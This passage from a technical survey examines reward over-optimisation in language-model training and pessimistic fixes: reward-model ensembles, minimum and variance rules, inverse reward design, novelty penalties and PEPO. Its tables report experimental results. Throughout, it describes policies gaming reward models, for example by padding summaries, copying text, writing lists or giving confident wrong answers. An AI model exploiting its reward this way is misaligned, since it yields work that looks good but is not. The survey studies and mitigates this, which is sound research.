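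The missing information has to come from an outside measure of quality whose errors are unrelated to those of the proxies. Careful human judgement or checking a mathematical answer can provide one. Everitt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for agents that can learn about a state's reward from other sources, such as a supervisor's evaluation. If at most q places give corrupt readings, the agent can learn the true reward of every state that it can observe either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. With q = 1, three observations are enough, because two correct ones outvote the corrupt one. Under the same assumption, taking the minimum of two observations would be enough to avoid overrating a state, but it could still underrate the state badly.

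Anchors have errors too. Afrin and Shihab showed that noise in an anchor looks exactly like an error shared by all the proxies, so using a single imperfect anchor overestimates the shared error. Using two anchors with unrelated errors avoids this, because the noise cancels when one multiplies the errors measured against the first anchor by those measured against the second and averages the products. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, estimates from one anchor rose from 0.87 to 1.63 as its noise grew, while estimates from two anchors stayed near 0.62.

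### Afrin and Shihab's audits

Afrin and Shihab also derived a limit on how much search can exploit the remaining error. If an agent picks the best-scoring of K candidates and the error of the proxies' average score has a variance of v, the chosen response's score is too high by at most √(2v · ln K) on average, apart from any offset that applies to every response to the prompt. For five proxies with correlation 0.25 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 2.35, against an actual value of 2.05. The limit assumes that the errors' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It held in all 120 settings of a simulation with normal errors, which checks the arithmetic but doesn't test the limit on real reward models.

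Their main test on real models used five reward models and a small language model that wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school math problems. An exact check of the final answer served as the anchor. They held out 120 problems for the final comparison and tried every combination of the five reward models. The table shows the share of those 120 problems on which each rule picked a correct answer using all five reward models.

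| Rule for combining the scores | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on other problems | 7.5% |
| CARE, a method that models shared causes of error | 9.2% |
| Average | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 10.8% |
| Average weighted to reduce the variance of the error | 10.8% |

The minimum beat the average by one problem out of 120, which is too small a difference to favor either. Averaging five models beat the typical single model by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how far the scores overstated quality. But a correct answer was available for about 37% of the problems, and every rule missed most of those. The generator solved only 3% of problems on a single try, so the results may not hold for stronger generators.

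An earlier audit compared one model with a panel of four, using a separate reward model as the anchor. The panel lowered the overstatement of the chosen response from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The loss in quality fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The audit tried only a few combinations, so part of the change may come from which models were added.

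The anchors were a weak point. Two reward models from different families agreed moderately about answers to the mathematics problems, with a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to prefer opposite responses. A learned judge is therefore a poor anchor for tasks without a checkable answer. Even when answers could be checked, Afrin and Shihab's method for certifying a limit on the error gave no useful limit from 80 pairs of answers. They estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

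### Reward models learned from limited data

A reward model trained on human preferences has both kinds of error. Let r̂ be the learned reward, and let r̄ be the reward that the same training would produce with unlimited labels from the same people. Then

r̂ − r = (r̂ − r̄) + (r̄ − r)

The first bracket is estimation error, which shrinks with more labels. The second is misspecification, which remains because the labellers make systematic mistakes or the model can't represent what they care about. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) makes a similar division for predictive models in general and finds that most practitioners ignore the part due to misspecification.

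Pessimism can reduce the estimation error, as the next table shows for three reward models trained from different starting points.

| Response | True quality | Score with unlimited labels | Three models' scores | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct answer | 4 | 4 | 3.8, 4.1, 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Off-topic reply unlike any in the data | 0 | 0 | 6.0, −1.0, 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Wrong answer in a confident tone that labellers like | 1 | 5 | 4.9, 5.2, 5.0 | 4.9 |

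An agent trained on the first model alone would choose the off-topic reply. Taking the minimum rules out that reply, but the confident wrong answer then scores highest, and more labels from the same people would only increase the models' confidence in it. Eisenstein and colleagues show real examples of both cases. In one, an ensemble lowered the score of an off-topic response that a single model had rated highly. In the other, every model gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

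Taking the minimum also leaves some estimation error uncorrected, because reward models trained on the same preference pairs share errors that come from the data, as do critics trained on the same dataset. Training each model on a different sample would reveal these errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several existing models as evaluators, and the ensemble's reward kept rising after accuracy on mathematics problems began to fall.

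More data can even remove protection that pessimism provided by accident. Suppose labellers overrate a certain style by 1 point, individual labels have a standard deviation of 2, and the agent subtracts two standard errors from each estimate. With n labels, the penalty is 4/√n. This offsets the labellers' bias up to 16 labels, but with 400 labels the penalty is only 0.2, and the agent starts to favour the style. The uncertainty penalties for learned simulators failed in a similar way when the simulator became accurate.

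New labels on the agent's own outputs can correct a reward model. If the model overrates a response because it lacks data, a person who reads the response will mark it down, and retraining will lower its score. Relabeling fixes a misspecified objective only if the new labels come from a better source than the old ones, such as an expert who checks a confident answer and finds that it is wrong.

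## What happened when pessimism was applied to reward models?

Ensembles of reward models usually guided language models better than a single reward model did, but they didn't remove faults that every member shared. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards was not consistently better than taking the average. An earlier experiment with simulated robots instead applied pessimism to a reward that a designer had written by hand.

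### Planning for the worst reward that fits

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about the goal, not as the goal itself. Designers write rewards with particular environments in mind, so a reward shows only which behaviour they want in those environments. The robot should therefore consider every reward that would have led to similar behaviour there.

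In the paper's example, a robot must reach a target and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and none of the training maps contain any. The robot would have behaved the same in training whatever value the true reward gave to lava, so it can't infer that value from the stated reward.

1. It assumes that designers tend to state rewards that produce good behaviour in training. Let w be the weights of a possible true reward, and φ the average amounts of dirt, grass and so on that the stated reward leads a robot to cross in training. The probability that the designer would choose this stated reward is proportional to exp(β · w · φ), where β measures the designer's skill.
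2. It uses Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible true reward.
3. It draws a sample of rewards from those probabilities.
4. It plans the route that does best under the worst reward in the sample.

Suppose the stated reward gives 10 points for a short route across one patch of lava and 8 for a detour. The sample contains three rewards, which add −20, 0 and 20 points for lava.

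| Route | Lava at −20 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +20 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | −10 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that maximised the average of the sampled rewards would ignore the uncertainty and drive into the lava, while one that maximised their minimum would take the detour. The sampled rewards disagree about lava because training did not determine its value, whereas critics trained on the stated reward would all learn the same value for it.

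As with reward models, taking the minimum makes sense only if the possible rewards share a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by setting the average score in the training environment to zero.

The test maps were grids with 5% lava, while the training maps had only dirt and grass around the target. In one version, the robot could detect lava directly. In another, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings on lava, and one of them indicated a target. The hardest version had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per cell and a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The robot that reasoned about possible rewards entered lava less often than one that took the stated reward literally. Both did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could misclassify lava as a target.

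The method also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold that the designer forgot to mention. It can't help if the true reward is not among the candidates, and it assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### How language models exploit reward models

A reward model trained on labelled pairs of responses turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability. If it scores response A one point above response B, it predicts that labellers will prefer A 73% of the time. Developers use labelled pairs, directly or through a reward model, in three main ways.

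- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to write responses with high scores. It usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point.
- Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model.

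Over-optimisation is the Goodhart effect in this setting, in which quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows why it can set in suddenly. The ideal solution to the RLHF problem multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An error in a response's score therefore affects its probability exponentially. Suppose the original model writes a certain bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model gives that response a higher score than the others, which all get the same score. The table shows how often the trained model would write it.

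| KL penalty λ | Overrated by 1 point | Overrated by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 12.9% |

Halving the error in the reward estimate limits the damage as much as doubling the KL penalty. But a stronger penalty also weakens the effect of correct scores, so improving the reward estimate is the more attractive remedy.

### A controlled test with a stand-in for human judgement

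Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many thousands of responses, which is expensive to get from human labellers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had avoided this expense by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans. Coste, Anwar and colleagues used the same setup to test ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

1. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions.
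2. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, marked the better response in each pair. In the main experiments, Coste and colleagues then flipped 25% of the labels at random, because human labellers often disagree about that much.
3. They trained five much smaller reward models on all the labels, changing only the random seed.
4. They optimised the language model against the ensemble, using either best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt or 3,000 steps of PPO, the standard algorithm for RLHF.

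They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. For scores of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, the average is 2, the minimum is 1, and subtracting half the variance gives 1.75. Variance is a squared quantity, so doubling all the scores would quadruple this penalty. The right multiple therefore depends on the scale of the scores.

With best-of-n, all three rules raised the final gold score above that of a single reward model, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so the next table gives win rates instead. Each is the share of prompts on which the ensemble led to a response with a higher gold score than a single reward model did, with 25% of the labels flipped.

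| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Average | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters | Best-of-12,500 | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The minimum won 58.3% of the comparisons in the first setting and 57.9% in the fourth. Pessimism therefore added little to averaging under best-of-n, although the average over-optimised somewhat when labels were noisy. Pessimism mattered more under PPO. With the smallest reward models, the average was no better than a single model.

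Coste and colleagues found that disagreement between the reward models was a likely reason. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximised the average score, but rose by only about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty. If one reward model badly overrates a response, it can raise the average even when the others rate the response correctly, and PPO keeps moving towards such responses.

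The two pessimistic rules did not stop over-optimisation under PPO on their own, but they did with a KL coefficient of 0.01, without notably lowering quality. With that coefficient, they remained stable when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered quality significantly. Ensembles of four and five reward models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

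Choosing the best single reward model in advance would not have been a reliable substitute for an ensemble, because the model with the highest error on held-out labels was not over-optimised, while others with lower errors were.

The setup favoured ensembles. The gold model provided the labels and measured quality, and the flipped labels were random, so they didn't teach the reward models a shared bias towards some style. Apart from preferences that the small models couldn't represent, most of the error was estimation error, which ensembles can reduce. Human labellers may make systematic errors as well as random ones.

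### Faults that every reward model shared

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying to users as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles, where the reward model predicted whether the article supported the summary.

They also varied how much ensemble members had in common. At each of three sizes, they trained five language models from scratch, with different starting weights and different samples of text. They then fine-tuned each one into five reward models per task, changing only the random seed. An ensemble could contain five models that were pretrained separately, or five that shared pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

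All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out labels. On the Reddit task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed only when they scored responses that optimisation had selected. When one of them picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its own choice 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored it 2.35. Measured against the models with different pretraining, the overestimate was 0.53, and models with the same pretraining shared about half of it.

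The next table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-n, using the average score of the largest reward models, beat one from the original language model. A still larger reward model judged the comparisons.

| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

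Ensembles also delayed over-optimisation in RLHF but did not prevent it. The table gives the judge's average score for assistant replies with small reward models of 220 million parameters each. A lower KL coefficient lets the language model move further from its starting point.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds, average | Five pretraining seeds, average |
|---|---|---|---|
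| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The judge was trained on the same labels as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used a general language model that hadn't been trained on those labels as the judge, they detected more over-optimisation in RLHF.

Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models didn't prevent five of the habits that the language models picked up in RLHF.

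| Task | Habit | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Writing answers as lists | About 50% of answers, against 8% in the labelled data |
| Reddit summaries | Writing at greater length | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | The longest copied passage doubled |
| News summaries | Writing very little | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries | Leaving out figures | The share of numbers in the text fell rapidly |

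Some of these habits exaggerated labellers' real preferences. Labellers liked slightly longer Reddit summaries with slightly more copying, and optimisation pushed both far beyond anything in the data. A news summary that makes few claims has few chances to contradict the article, so brevity was an easy strategy that every reward model favoured. Lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected responses.

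Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their analysis of the five habits used the average of the members' scores, so it doesn't directly show how the minimum would have performed. When each of the five members guided training alone, the rate of lists reached about 50% with only three of them. If the other two gave lists lower scores, a minimum might have limited that habit. It could not have helped with the news summaries, where every member led to the same result.

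Ensembles with separate pretraining also take a lot of computation, since each member requires training a language model from scratch. Even less demanding ensembles take extra memory and computation, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) sought a way to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

### A novelty penalty from one predictor

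*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) also replaces the ensemble, using a second network that detects unfamiliar responses. The method, called caution, has four steps.

1. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, answers the training questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.
2. A predictor network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of those answers.
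3. For a new answer, the method measures how far the prediction is from the real representation. The error tends to be large for answers unlike those in step 1.
4. It subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and selects the answer with the highest result.

The penalty depends on novelty and doesn't require reward models to disagree. Yu, Wu and Block tested it with up to 512 answers per question, counting an answer as good only if it was correct. BBH-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics, whereas the predictor had learned only from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

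| Benchmark | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

When the reward model alone chose the answer, accuracy rose with n and then fell, reaching 1.7% on BBH-Hard. The pessimism penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, but on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best.

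On GSM8K, accuracy didn't depend much on the strength of the penalty. On a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), strengths of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% at n = 512. The predictor's target mattered more. When the predictor learned to imitate a random network instead of the reward model, the highest accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%. A more powerful predictor also did worse, because it reproduced unfamiliar answers too well to distinguish them from familiar ones.

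In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That answer also lacked the required format for the final number, so part of the gain may come from selecting properly formatted answers. A novelty penalty also does little to correct common mistakes, because the predictor learns from the language model's typical output, where those mistakes already appear.

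### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model whose score a designer could lower, but it over-optimises too. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the minimum to the language models themselves. Its method, PEPO, splits the labelled pairs into equal parts and trains one copy of the model on each part. The copies share most of their parameters to save memory. PEPO then corrects each copy's probabilities for an arbitrary offset, weights each possible response by its lowest corrected probability across the copies, and rescales the weights.

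| Response | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Lowest | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 10% | 20% |

Each copy ranks a different response as most likely, but the method favours B, which is reasonably likely under both. Because nobody can list every possible response to a prompt, one copy proposes a response, and the method accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any copy gives it divided by the proposer's own. In this example it would reject half the proposals, and the more the copies' probabilities differ, the longer a reply takes. For their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster approximation that applies the rule to each word fragment in turn.

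Splitting the data also makes the copies more independent than the reward models of Coste and Eisenstein, which all learned from the same labels. A mistaken label can affect only one copy, but each copy has less data to learn from.

Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO's loss shrinks as the dataset grows, provided that the data cover the responses of one good policy. As in offline reinforcement learning, the data don't have to cover every response. The proof applies to problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, and it requires many copies. By their formula, 100 prompts with 10 possible responses each would need 43 copies for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability, though two or three were enough in practice.

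Their experiments used language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs (passes through the data) and then got clearly worse, while PEPO improved and stayed stable. The version of DPO with the lowest error on held-out labels wasn't the best one. The table shows the share of comparisons that PEPO and two other pessimistic variants of DPO won against the original model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model judges the responses. Each method is shown at its best epoch.

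| Model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The two rival methods assume that developers know which model generated the labelled responses, but these came from a mixture that included proprietary models. Barla and colleagues suggest that the gap would be narrower if the original model had generated the responses. Adding more copies than necessary made PEPO worse on both 7-billion-parameter models.

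Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) show in *Sail into the Headwind* why keeping a language model close to its starting point isn't enough to prevent overestimation. In their example with three responses, the data contain plenty of evidence about the best response but only one comparison involving a poor one. When one response is worth one point more than another, labellers still prefer the worse one about 27% of the time. If they do so in that single comparison, DPO and several of its variants overrate the poor response. With a probability of about 10% or more, these methods lose over 0.15 of a possible reward of 1, even when the best policy is close to the starting model.

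Rashidinejad and Tian also describe the opposite failure. If a good response is rare in the data and labellers happen to reject it, training teaches the model to avoid it, and a model that was already the best possible gets worse. Pessimism about rare responses doesn't prevent this, since it lowers their value further. Their method, POWER-DL, therefore has two parts. One reduces the influence of high rewards that have little support in the data, and the other gradually adjusts unreliable labels until they no longer affect training. POWER-DL improved on DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2, and it maintained or improved scores on mathematics problems, which DPO sometimes lowered.

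### Average, minimum or penalty?

Eisenstein and colleagues give the most direct comparison of the rules on human labels. The table shows win rates against the original language model for best-of-n selection using five separately pretrained reward models.

| Task and size of reward model | Single | Average | Minimum | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 73.1% |
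| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 89.5% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.1% | 74.8% |
| Assistant replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 77.9% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.2% | 79.7% |

Using an ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining its scores. The average did best in five of the six settings, and pessimism helped only with the smallest reward models on the Reddit task. This fits the results of Coste and colleagues, whose pessimistic rules helped most clearly with small reward models, noisy labels and the stronger optimisation of PPO. In those conditions one member is more likely to be badly wrong, and averaging lets the language model exploit its errors. When the members are more accurate, taking the minimum mostly discards useful information,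 and a good response can get a low reward because one member underrates it.

The pattern has exceptions. In RLHF on assistant replies with the smallest reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, training on the average reward from five separately pretrained models gave a score of 1.22, and subtracting a standard deviation from that reward lowered the score to 0.64. With five models that differed only in fine-tuning, the same subtraction raised the score from 0.04 to 0.24. Afrin and Shihab's audit of mathematics answers doesn't show that either rule is better.

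Fu and Xue compared the rules again in *UMM-RM* (October 2026), using ensembles of four reward models. On labelled pairs of helpful replies, the average chose the preferred response 55.0% of the time, the minimum 54.8% and the variance penalty 54.6%. The single reward model chose it 44.6% of the time. Random guessing would get 50%, so all the reward models in this test were weak. Fu and Xue's own method trains several specialised parts inside one reward model, then merges them into a single network. During PPO it generally reached higher gold scores than the three ensemble rules while using only as much computation as one model, but its gold scores still fell after peaking.

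Theory also supports averaging, under strong assumptions. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that if a language model trains on the average of n reward models, its expected true reward approaches what training on the true reward would achieve, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The proof assumes that scores are bounded, that the reward models are independent, and that for every response, errors average to zero across possible reward models.

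The last condition rules out shared faults like those Eisenstein and colleagues found, which averaging can't remove. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such systematic biases to future work.
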